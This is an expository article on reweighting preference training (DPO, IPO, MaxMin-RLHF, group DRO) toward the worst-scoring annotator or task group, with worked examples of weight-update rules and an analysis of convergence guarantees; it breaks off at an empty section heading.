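# Reweighting preference training toward the worst-scoring group: convergence, oscillation and overcorrection

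## Training on preferences when groups disagree

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text and adjust it to give the kind of answer people prefer. To collect the training data, they show people a prompt with two or more candidate answers and ask them to pick one. Most methods then fit a single model to all these comparisons and judge it by its average fit. This works less well when the people making the comparisons want different things, or when the data mix easy and hard tasks, because the average can be good even when the result for one group is poor.

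One family of remedies gives each group a weight and raises it while that group scores worst. A group can be any labelled subset of the training data, such as the annotators from one country or the prompts of one task. Its weight is its share of the training objective, so the weights are never negative and sum to one. Changing the weights changes the scores, which then change the weights again. Because of this feedback, the weights may settle, oscillate or concentrate on one group.

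### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, and the dataset stores the result as a preference pair consisting of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l.

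People can disagree about which of two answers is better without either answer being a mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One answer offers comfort through faith, and the other gives secular advice. To find out how common such disagreements are, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts and answers written to differ along known dimensions of values, such as traditional against secular. Preferences varied widely within each country.

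Preferences also differ between countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person was from, using their answers to a values survey. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. So knowing someone's country helps predict their preferences, but a country label also groups together people who disagree.

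To train on such data, researchers need a link between an answer's quality and the odds that a person picks it. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score, its reward r, and makes the choice depend only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have the same reward, each is chosen half the time. When their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer is chosen about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these percentages.

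Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit that number to the comparisons by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) on average. This is the reward model. They then train the language model itself, which the field calls the policy and writes π, to produce answers with high reward, subject to a penalty:

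maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. The KL strength, β, sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

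### DPO, IPO and what β does

Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model. The penalised problem above has an exact solution: the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Read backwards, that formula gives the reward of any answer in terms of the policy, as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the log-ratio margin,

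h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

which records how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(βh), and ordinary gradient descent can minimise it directly.

When all the labels on a pair agree, this loss keeps falling as h grows without limit, so the best policy gives the rejected answer probability zero however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labels will all favor it about half the time. In their small experiments with three answers and a consistent ranking among them, DPO ended at a deterministic policy for every KL strength they tried.

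Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target. Up to a constant factor its loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

At β = 1/2 the target is 1, and at β = 0.1 it is 5. A stronger penalty therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference regardless of the labels. The squared form also makes the effect of disagreement easy to compute. If a share p of the labels on a pair favours the first answer and the rest favour the second, the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2β). This is the target multiplied by the first answer's lead, so an even split gives a margin of zero.

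### Why an average favours large groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive what a single reward model learns from a mixed population. If group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and prefers the first answer with probability p_u, the best-fitting model predicts Σ η(u) · p_u, the average of the groups' preferences weighted by their share of the data. They also prove a lower bound on the gap between this shared reward and the one that would suit a given group. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences differ more from the other groups'.

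The KL strength β then determines how strongly the policy follows the average preference. If ten annotators choose answer 1 for every one who chooses answer 2, the best-fitting reward gap is log 10, or about 2.3, which accurately reflects the split. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of answer 1 by exp(2.3/β). This factor is 10 at β = 1 but 10 billion at β = 0.1, where the policy practically never gives the minority's answer.

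Chakraborty and colleagues tested the reward model, using GPT-4 in place of human annotators. They varied the ratio of two user groups with different tastes and measured the reward model's accuracy on each group.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

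Most of the harm to the minority is already present at a ratio of 2:1, a fairly mild imbalance. From that ratio on, the reward model orders more than half of the minority's pairs wrongly, so any policy that follows it will move away from what the minority wants. Compared with the balanced case, the majority gains about five points and the minority loses 28. Simulated annotators are more consistent than people, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the direction of the effect follows from the averaging formula.

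Real datasets are at least this lopsided. Agarwal and colleagues note that people in the United States and the United Kingdom make up more than 40% of PRISM's participants, though the dataset spans 75 countries.

Dividing each group's weight by its number of examples is a fixed correction for differences in group size. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, argue that groups also differ in how hard their preferences are to learn. A correction for size treats two groups of equal size the same, even if one is harder to learn, which is a reason to let the weights respond to the scores during training.

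Any such scheme needs group labels and preference data in which the disagreement appears. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers unlabeled users who may each contribute only one comparison, and concludes that they cannot be sorted into clusters. Clustering becomes possible with many comparisons per person; Chakraborty and colleagues recovered their simulated groups by alternately assigning users to reward models and refitting the models. The disagreement can also be missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained any answer expressing traditional values. If annotators never see the faith-based reply to the message about loss, no choice of weights will make the training reflect that some of them prefer it.

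### The worst-group objective

The alternative to a good average is to make the worst result as good as possible. Write L_g(π) for the average loss of policy π on the data of group g. The worst-group objective is

minimise over π the maximum over g of L_g(π).

In terms of rewards, this means maximising the smallest group reward, hence the name max-min. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this objective for classifiers, calling it group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

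Chakraborty and colleagues defend the objective for human preferences on egalitarian grounds: a society should first improve the position of its worst-off members. The obvious objection is that other people lose out, and Ramesh and colleagues concede that the objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance. Another concern is statistical. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, report that MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward model for each group, performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, even though minorities are the groups it is meant to protect.

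The word "group" covers two rather different things in this literature. It may mean people, as with annotators from different countries, or it may mean tasks and topics, such as mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Much of the evidence on how the weights behave during training comes from tasks. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), for example, applies a worst-task objective to reasoning problems and tracks the weight on each task. (GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt; the "group" in its name is that batch of answers. Ramesh and colleagues use the same four letters for their own method, group-robust preference optimization, which is unrelated.)

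The algebra is the same whether the groups are people or tasks, but the groups conflict in different ways. A chemistry question and a mathematics question are different prompts, so a policy can in principle answer both well, and the two tasks compete mainly for the model's capacity. Two groups of people, however, can want opposite answers to the same prompt. Results from tasks are therefore good evidence of how the weights behave, but weaker evidence of what happens when no answer suits everyone.

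The link between the worst-group objective and group weights is a short piece of arithmetic. For a fixed policy, take any weights w_g and form the weighted average of the group losses, Σ w_g · L_g(π). An average cannot exceed its largest term. It equals that term when all the weight sits on the group with the largest loss. Hence

max over g of L_g(π) = max over w of Σ w_g · L_g(π),

and minimising the worst group's loss is the same as minimising a weighted loss whose weights come out as unfavourably as possible. If several groups tie for last place, any split of the weight among them reaches the same maximum.

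Rewritten this way, training is a two-player zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy to minimize the weighted loss and the other picks the weights to maximize it. An equilibrium is a policy and a set of weights where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Ramesh and colleagues show that one exists for DPO when the policy is log-linear, which corresponds to training only the final layer of a language model. Their argument relies on the loss being convex in the trained parameters, which is no longer true when the whole network is trained.

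### A two-group example

An example with one variable is enough to show how the game works. Take the message about loss, where group A always prefers the answer that speaks of faith and group B always prefers the secular one. Let t be the policy's log-ratio margin on this pair, positive when training has moved the policy towards A's answer and negative when it has moved towards B's. The policy can't condition on a user's group, so the same t applies to both groups.

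With IPO at β = 1/2, the target margin is 1 in the direction each group prefers. On the disputed pair, A's loss is (t − 1)² and B's is (t + 1)².

Each group also has other pairs, on unrelated prompts and equally many for both. A's labels there are consistent and the policy fits them exactly, at no cost. On c of B's pairs, however, B's own labels are coin flips, perhaps because its members split evenly. A margin s on such a pair costs ½(s − 1)² + ½(s + 1)² = s² + 1, which is never less than 1. With the policy at its best on those pairs, the group losses, summed over pairs, are

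L_A = (t − 1)² and L_B = (t + 1)² + c.

Now let c = 2, so that each group has three pairs. For any weights w_A and w_B, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives the policy's margin, t = w_A − w_B.

| Weights (A, B) | t | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
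| 0, 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Equal weights leave the policy neutral, at t = 0, with a loss of 1 for A and 3 for B. The worst-group solution is where the two losses are equal. Solving (t − 1)² = (t + 1)² + 2 gives t = −0.5, where both losses are 2.25. Moving right from there raises B's loss and moving left raises A's, so no other t has a smaller maximum. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between the two answers, the faith-based answer appears about 38% of the time at t = −0.5.

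Solving the game from the side of the player who chooses the weights gives the same result. If B's weight is w, the policy's best response is t = 1 − 2w, and the weighted loss is then 6w − 4w². This loss is largest at w = 3/4, where it equals 2.25.

The worst loss has fallen from 3 to 2.25, and the average has risen from 2 to 2.25, because B's loss fell by 0.75 while A's rose by 1.25. This is a bad trade if the aim is to minimize total loss, but an acceptable one if the worst-off group comes first. The solution leans towards B only because of the coin flips, which add loss that no policy can remove. If c were 0, the worst-group solution would be t = 0.

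Much also depends on the assumption that the policy does not receive the group as input. Sagawa and colleagues make the same assumption for their classifiers at test time. Ramesh and colleagues instead add the group's name to the prompt, which lets the policy have a separate margin for each group. In the example, it could then set t = 1 for A and t = −1 for B, and the losses would be 0 and 2 for any positive group weights.

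When the groups share one margin, the weights strongly affect the policy, and putting all the weight on the worst-off group overshoots. Under equal weights, that group is B. If B gets all the weight, the policy converges to t = −1, where A's loss is 4 and A becomes the worst-off group.

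## How group weights are updated from scores

Once A is the worst-scoring group, training can move weight back to it. How quickly this happens, and whether the weights settle at the right values, depends on the rule that turns scores into weights.

Every method of this kind scores each group under the current policy, sets the group weights from the scores, improves the policy under those weights, and then repeats. The two-group example starts with equal weights and t = 0, where A's loss is 1 and B's is 3. Suppose the rule then changes the weights to 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. The slope of the weighted loss, 2(t − (w_A − w_B)), is now 0.2, so gradient descent with a policy step of 0.1 moves t to −0.02. The new losses are 1.04 for A and 2.96 for B. Because B's loss is still higher, the next round raises its weight again.

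### Hard switching

The simplest rule gives all the weight to whichever group currently scores worst. Chakraborty and colleagues use it in the policy stage of MaxMin-RLHF, when they already have a separate reward model for each group. Their procedure is:

1. Estimate the average reward of the current policy's answers under each group's reward model.
2. Select the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward alone, minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at once.
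4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

This procedure stores no weights, so earlier turns matter only through their effect on the policy. A group that has scored worst a hundred times in a row loses all its weight as soon as another group scores slightly lower. The size of the gap doesn't matter either. In the two-group example, B gets full weight whether the losses are 1 and 3 or 2.25 and 2.26.

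The worst-group solution in that example requires 1/4 of the weight on A and 3/4 on B, which hard switching can only produce by alternating between them. Near t = −0.5, a gradient step on A's loss moves the policy three times as far as a step on B's loss. With small policy steps, the procedure therefore selects B about three times out of four, and t oscillates around −0.5.

Hard switching has no step size to tune for the weights, but it needs scores that are comparable across groups, which reward models do not guarantee. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model does not change how well the model fits the comparisons, but it can change which group scores lowest. The published algorithm does not put the reward models on a common scale, so which group counts as worst-off may depend partly on an arbitrary constant.

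### Why gradual updates replaced it

The older approach picks the worst group outright. Yonatan Oren and colleagues used it in 2019 to train language models on text from many topics. In the group DRO paper of the same year, Sagawa and colleagues write that the older algorithm had no convergence guarantee and that they saw instability under some settings, which they don't name. They changed the weights gradually instead, and describe this as important both for stability and for proving convergence.

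Hard switching may be unstable because the algorithm estimates each group's loss from a small batch of examples, which makes the estimates noisy. When two groups are nearly tied, a small error can move all the weight from one to the other. Under a gradual rule, the same error shifts the weights by perhaps a few per cent, and later errors in the opposite direction partly cancel it. MaxMin-RLHF returned to hard switching five years later, so the field has not settled on gradual updates.

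### Multiplicative weights

The replacement multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, training starts from some set of group weights, normally equal, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(weight step × loss).
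4. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
5. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's new weight.

At each step, only the sampled group's weight is increased, and rescaling then lowers the others. Over many draws, groups with higher losses gain weight relative to the rest because each draw raises their weight by more. Sagawa and colleagues use small batches instead of single examples in their experiments. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

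When scoring every group at every turn is affordable, the update is simpler. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), which compares ways of balancing several objectives in DPO training, includes this version as one of its methods, with objectives in the place of groups. If η is the weight step, the new weight is

w_g ← w_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_j w_j · exp(η · L_j).

With η = 0.1 and the starting losses of the two-group example, A's weight is multiplied by exp(0.1) and B's by exp(0.3). Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the weights of 0.45 and 0.55 used above.

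If the weights start equal, applying the formula repeatedly makes each group's weight proportional to exp(η × the sum of its losses so far), so the first turn counts as much as the latest. In the example, B's weight reaches 3/4, three times A's, when B's total loss exceeds A's by log(3)/0.1, or about 11. If the policy is then at t = −0.5, the two losses are equal, so both weights grow by the same factor and rescaling returns them to their previous values. The worst-group solution is therefore a fixed point of this rule.

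The long history also makes the rule slow to change direction. If the policy goes past −0.5, A has the higher loss, but B keeps more than half the weight until A's total loss has made up the whole difference of 11. With a very large weight step, nearly all the weight goes to the group with the largest total loss, which may no longer be the group doing worst, so raising the step doesn't turn the rule into hard switching.

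Storing the weights as logarithms is equivalent, and each update then adds η · L_g to the logarithm. *Multi-Task GRPO* also works with such numbers, called logits, and exponentiates and rescales them to get the weights, but it changes the update for reasons specific to that kind of training.

### The version for preference pairs

Ramesh and colleagues adapted multiplicative weights to preference data in group-robust preference optimization. Their Algorithm 1 differs mainly in how it draws examples. Let N be the number of preference pairs and N_g the number from group g.

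1. Draw a group with probability N_g/N, and a preference pair from that group.
2. Compute the DPO or IPO loss of the current policy on the pair.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × (N/N_g) × loss), and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair, multiplied by N/N_g and by the group's new weight.

The factor N/N_g offsets the difference in group sizes. A group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth of the time, but each of its pairs has ten times the effect. On average, the logarithm of each group's weight rises by η · L_g per turn before rescaling, as it does when the algorithm scores every group. Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a variant, used by Sagawa and colleagues, that picks groups with equal probability and drops the factor. They present the version above as the most numerically stable of those they studied.

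The text around Algorithm 1 writes the DPO loss as log σ(βh), without the minus sign in the paper's definition of the objective. An implementation that followed this text literally would lower the weights of the groups that do worst and train the policy towards the rejected answers.

For IPO with a log-linear policy, the paper gives a second algorithm that replaces the gradient step on the policy with an exact solution. It computes each group's loss on all of that group's data, updates all the weights, and then solves a least-squares problem to find the best policy under the new weights. In the two-group example, the exact solution after the first weight update is t = −0.1, whereas the gradient step reached only −0.02. Both algorithms use the same weight rule, but the policy adjusts fully to each weight update in the second and more slowly in the first.

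### Weights recomputed at each checkpoint

A third approach discards the old weights and calculates new ones from recent scores. *AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a language model that Microsoft uses to label and generate data for its Bing advertising system. The model handles several tasks, such as judging whether an advertisement fits a search query. It is reweighted during supervised training, in which it learns to reproduce given answers, so the evidence is related to preference training but doesn't come from it.

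1. At each checkpoint, measure the model on held-out data for each task and convert the result to a score s_g between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the shortfall, 1 − s_g, and raise it to a power a, which is at least 1.
3. Divide by the sum over all tasks, so that the weights add up to one.
4. Train with these weights until the next checkpoint.

Group g gets weight w_g = (1 − s_g)^a / Σ_j (1 − s_j)^a, where s_g is its score and a is a chosen power. If three tasks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 14%, 29% and 57% with a = 1. With a = 2 they are 5%, 19% and 76%, so a higher power puts more of the weight on the weakest task.

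The formula doesn't use the previous weights or any earlier scores, so a task that scored lowest for most of training loses its extra weight at the first checkpoint where it catches up. The weights stay fixed between checkpoints, however far the policy moves. Held-out scores have an advantage over training losses, because a model that has only memorised a small task's examples would still score low on that task.

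This rule generally does not lead to the worst-group solution. In the two-group example, each group's loss serves as its shortfall. At t = −0.5 the losses are equal, so the rule sets equal weights, which move the policy back towards t = 0. With a = 1, the weights and the policy are consistent only at t ≈ −0.25, where A's loss is 1.55 and B's is 2.57. With a = 4, they are consistent at t ≈ −0.39, where B's loss is 2.37, compared with 2.25 at the worst-group solution. Raising the power a brings the result closer to that solution but makes the weights more sensitive to small changes in the scores.

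| Rule | Carried over from earlier turns | Weights when both losses are 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard switching | Nothing | All on one group, depending on how the code breaks ties |
| Multiplicative weights | Each group's total past loss | The same as on the previous turn |
| Recomputed at checkpoints | Nothing | 1/2 each |

A developer may want a compromise between the average and the worst group. Hu and colleagues say they want to keep the model from over-optimizing tasks that are already strong while neglecting weak ones, and they do not present the rule as a way to minimise the largest loss. Their experiments compare the finished system with other models, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed. The system also weights individual examples, giving more weight to those on which the model has improved least since the previous checkpoint. A task on which the model has stopped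 improving therefore has more influence than its task weight alone suggests.

### A weight step means little without the loss scale

Multiplicative weights depend on the product of the weight step and the loss, so the step alone doesn't determine how fast the weights change. In the two-group example, each loss is a sum over three pairs. Averaging instead would divide every loss by three, and the weight step would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.3 to produce the same weights.

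Real training can involve much larger differences. Ramesh and colleagues used group-robust IPO with β = 0.01 to train a small language model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their weight step was only 5 × 10⁻⁷, but a step that small can still matter because the losses are large. At β = 0.01, IPO's target margin is 1/(2β) = 50. The policy starts out identical to the reference, with a margin of zero, so the loss on every pair starts at 50² = 2,500.

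China is the smallest group, with 309 of the 2,539 pairs, which makes its multiplier N/N_g about 8.2. A single Chinese pair at the start of training therefore multiplies the group's weight by

exp(5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8.2 × 2,500) ≈ exp(0.0103),

an increase of about 1% before rescaling. With DPO, the loss at zero margin is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, whatever the value of β. The same weight step would then raise the weight by about 0.0003% per pair. It would take some 3,600 such pairs to match the effect of one pair under IPO, and over a normal training run the weights would hardly move.

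The paper's own settings reflect this. In small synthetic experiments, Ramesh and colleagues used weight steps that were up to a million times larger.

| Experiment | Loss and β | Weight step | Loss at zero margin | Step × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | DPO, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic | IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Five-country survey | IPO, β = 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 | 0.00125 |

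The two synthetic settings differ by a factor of 50 in the weight step, but by only 1.4 in the product. The product in the survey experiment is at least 200 times smaller than in either, though that experiment also ran for many more turns.

The weights separate more slowly than a 1% change per pair would suggest, because every group's weight gets similar increases and rescaling removes the shared part. Only differences in loss move the weights apart in the long run. If one country's loss is 2,500 and another's is 2,750, the ratio of the second country's weight to the first's grows by about 0.0125% per turn on average and doubles in about 5,500 turns.

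The part of the loss that all groups share affects the weights when an algorithm scores only one group at a time, as Algorithm 1 does. Adding 1,000 to every loss would change nothing if every group were scored at each step, but in Algorithm 1 it makes the sampled group's weight increase more. With losses near 2,500, only a small part of each increase depends on how the group's loss compares with the others, and the rest occurs because the group was drawn.

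The scale also shifts during training. Once the policy's margin on a pair reaches 40, the IPO loss on that pair is 100, and the same weight step has a 25th of its original effect. In the survey experiment, Ramesh and colleagues also divided the policy step by ten and the weight step by two whenever the worst group's validation loss had not improved for 4,000 iterations. They credit this schedule with keeping training stable, but each cut made the weight step five times larger relative to the policy step.

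The checkpoint rule has no weight step, and multiplying all the shortfalls by the same number doesn't affect it. But it is sensitive to where a perfect score lies. Tasks that score 0.98 and 0.96 have shortfalls of 0.02 and 0.04, so with a = 1 the second gets twice the weight of the first. If a stricter metric scores the same tasks at 0.58 and 0.56, the weights are almost equal, although the gap between the scores is the same.

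### Weighting the loss or sampling more often

A training program can apply a group weight by multiplying the loss on the group's examples or by drawing those examples more often. Both give the same gradient on average, Σ w_g · ∇L_g. With plain gradient descent and small steps, they lead to nearly the same model.

Loss weighting and sampling behave differently when a small group has a large weight. In the waterbird data of Sagawa and colleagues, the smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, so giving it a quarter of the objective raises its influence about 21-fold. Under loss weighting, training uses each of the 56 photographs once per pass through the data and takes a step about 21 times the normal size. Under sampling, it uses each one about 21 times per pass and takes normal steps. The repeated steps are less likely to overshoot than a single large one, because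 the program recomputes the gradient each time and the steps shrink as the model learns the photograph.

Common training tools widen the difference, because they can weaken a large gradient multiplier but don't undo the effect of drawing a group more often. Many programs clip gradients, shrinking any gradient above a set size, which can cancel much of a 21-fold multiplier. Optimizers such as AdamW, which Ramesh and colleagues used for the survey experiment, divide each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which also dampens an occasional large gradient.

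Sagawa and colleagues combine the two methods. They sample the groups equally, which corrects for differences in group size, and multiply the loss by a weight that changes with the scores. They chose equal sampling alone as the baseline because an earlier study had found it more effective than similar alternatives. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for three classification tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Equal sampling with group DRO weights |
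|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the gain on the two image tasks. On the sentence task, it slightly hurts the worst group, and only the responsive weights help. The comparison is imperfect because the group DRO models for the image tasks could also use an extra adjustment for group size. Still, the results support the argument that groups differ in difficulty as well as in size.

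In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers it learns from, so drawing a group's prompts more often produces new answers, while a larger loss weight only increases the effect of the answers already generated.

Sampling by weight can also distort the scores. If a program draws groups in proportion to their weights and updates a group's weight only when that group is drawn, groups with large weights get more increases because they are drawn more often. A group with a weight near zero is hardly ever scored, so it can get worse without its weight rising. The program can correct for this by dividing each loss by the probability of drawing the group, just as the factor N/N_g corrects for group size. It can also score every group separately on held-out data, as AdNanny does.

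Descriptions of these methods do not always make clear whether the weights apply to the loss or to sampling. *AdNanny* multiplies each task's loss by its weight in the training objective, but calls the same number a sampling weight in the accompanying text. A program that did both would apply the weight twice, so weights of 1/4 and 3/4 would act like 1/10 and 9/10.

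## What the convergence guarantees promise

Researchers have proved that several of these loops converge, including the one Ramesh and colleagues use for preference data. The proofs rest on assumptions that a fully trained language model does not meet. Most of the proofs also apply to an average of all the models visited during training, which developers do not normally keep.

### Three senses of convergence

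"Converge" can refer to three different things:

- The average iterate, which is the mean of all the models visited, converges if its worst-group loss approaches the lowest value any policy can reach.
- The last iterate, which is the model held at the end, converges if its own worst-group loss approaches that value.
- The group weights converge if they settle at fixed values.

The average of the iterates can converge even when the last iterate does not. In the two-group example, suppose the margin t alternates between −0.3 and −0.7. The worst-group loss is 2.49 (group B) at −0.3 and 2.89 (group A) at −0.7. At the average margin, −0.5, both groups have a loss of 2.25, which is the lowest achievable worst-group loss, but stopping the run at any step returns one of the two worse models.

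The weights can also keep moving after the policy has settled. If two groups have identical preferences, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the policy.

### Regret and the average iterate

The standard proof treats training as repeated play of the game between policy and weights. Its main tool is regret, which compares a player's total result with that of the best single choice the player could have made throughout, chosen in hindsight. Write θ_i for the trained parameters at step i, W_i for the full set of group weights at that step, and L(θ, W) for the weighted loss. Over T steps,

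policy regret = Σ L(θ_i, W_i) − min over θ of Σ L(θ, W_i),

weight regret = max over W of Σ L(θ_i, W) − Σ L(θ_i, W_i).

Suppose the two-group example spends ten steps at equal weights and t = 0. The weighted loss is 2 per step, or 20 in total. Putting all the weight on B would have given a total of 30, so the weight regret is 10. The policy regret is zero because t = 0 is the best response to equal weights. A player has low regret if its regret per step shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Here the weight regret stays at 1 per step as long as the weights don't move.

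If both players have low regret, the average iterate approaches the worst-group optimum. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) prove this in a few lines in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*. Let θ̄ be the average of the T models and V the lowest worst-group loss that any θ can reach.

1. If every group's loss is convex, the loss of the average model is at most the average of the losses: L_g(θ̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ L_g(θ_i). The worst-group loss of θ̄ is therefore at most the maximum over W of (1/T) Σ L(θ_i, W).
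2. By the definition of weight regret, that maximum equals (1/T) Σ L(θ_i, W_i) plus the weight regret divided by T.
3. By the definition of policy regret, (1/T) Σ L(θ_i, W_i) equals the minimum over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, W_i) plus the policy regret divided by T.
4. That minimum is at most V. The worst-group solution has no group loss above V, so its weighted loss is at most V under any weights.

Put together,

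worst-group loss of θ̄ ≤ V + (policy regret + weight regret) / T.

In the ten-step example, the worst loss is 3 and V is 2.25. The difference of 0.75 is within the regret of 1 per step.

It remains to show that the usual updates have low regret. For multiplicative weights with K groups, losses between 0 and M, and every group scored at each step, the weight regret is at most

ln K / η + η · M² · T / 2.

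The first term is large when the weight step η is small, because the weights then take a long time to leave their equal starting values. The second is large when η is large, because the weights then change too much in response to each loss. The sum is smallest at η = √(2 ln K / T) / M, which is inversely proportional to the size of the losses and gives a regret of M · √(2T ln K). The regret per step falls as 1/√T. Gradient descent on a convex loss gives the policy a regret of the same order, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

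These step sizes depend on T, so the developer has to fix the length of training in advance. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement by shrinking both step sizes during training, but the error then has an extra factor of log T.

The same argument applies to hard switching. With exact scores, its weight regret is never above zero because it puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss at every step. For convex losses, its average iterate therefore converges whenever the policy regret is low. With noisy scores, the weight regret can be positive, so the guarantee no longer follows.

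The checkpoint rule fails the test. In the two-group example with a = 1, it settles at 62% of the weight on B, although B always has the higher loss, so the weight regret stays at about 0.38 per step however long training lasts.

### Proposition 3 and the smallest group

The formal guarantee for group-robust preference optimization is Proposition 3 of Ramesh and colleagues. It assumes that the loss on every preference pair

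- is convex in the trained parameters,
- lies between 0 and some bound B, and
- is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most G per unit of movement in the parameters.

The parameters must also stay inside a convex set of radius D. Under these conditions, the expected worst-group loss of the average iterate exceeds the optimum by an amount of order T^(−1/2). The appendix gives the constants:

error ≤ 2 · √( 10 · (N / N_min) · (D²G² + K · B² · ln K) / T ),

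where N is the number of preference pairs and N_min the number in the smallest group. The bound comes from a general result on noisy two-player problems by Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*.

The factor N/N_min comes from the multiplier N/N_g in Algorithm 1. For a group with share p of the data, the multiplier is 1/p. Its average square is p · (1/p)² = 1/p, so small groups make the updates noisier. If the smallest group shrinks from 20% to 2% of the data, N/N_min rises from 5 to 50, and the bound requires ten times as many steps for the same error.

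Part of that increase comes from a shortcut in the proof. For the we
s term, the derivation first obtains the sum of N/N_g over all groups, then replaces it with K times the largest N/N_g. With five equal groups, both are 25. If one group has 2% of the data and the other four have 24.5% each, the sum is 66, but the replacement is 250. For the policy term, the full factor of ten can be necessary when the small group holds nearly all the weight.

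The bound is also too loose to predict how long a run will take. In the five-country survey experiment, every pair starts with an IPO loss of 2,500, so B is at least that large. To guarantee an error of 250, a tenth of the starting loss, the weight term alone requires about 264,000 single-pair steps, or about 130 passes over the training data. Proposition 3 is useful for showing how the error scales with T and with the size of the smallest group.

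The appendix also covers the variant that picks groups with equal probability, which replaces the factor N/N_min with K. With five groups, the smallest holding 2% of the data, the factor falls from 50 to 5. (Proposition 6, which states this result, omits K, but the bound derived in its proof includes it.) By this measure, equal sampling is better when group sizes are very uneven.

### How many samples the problem needs

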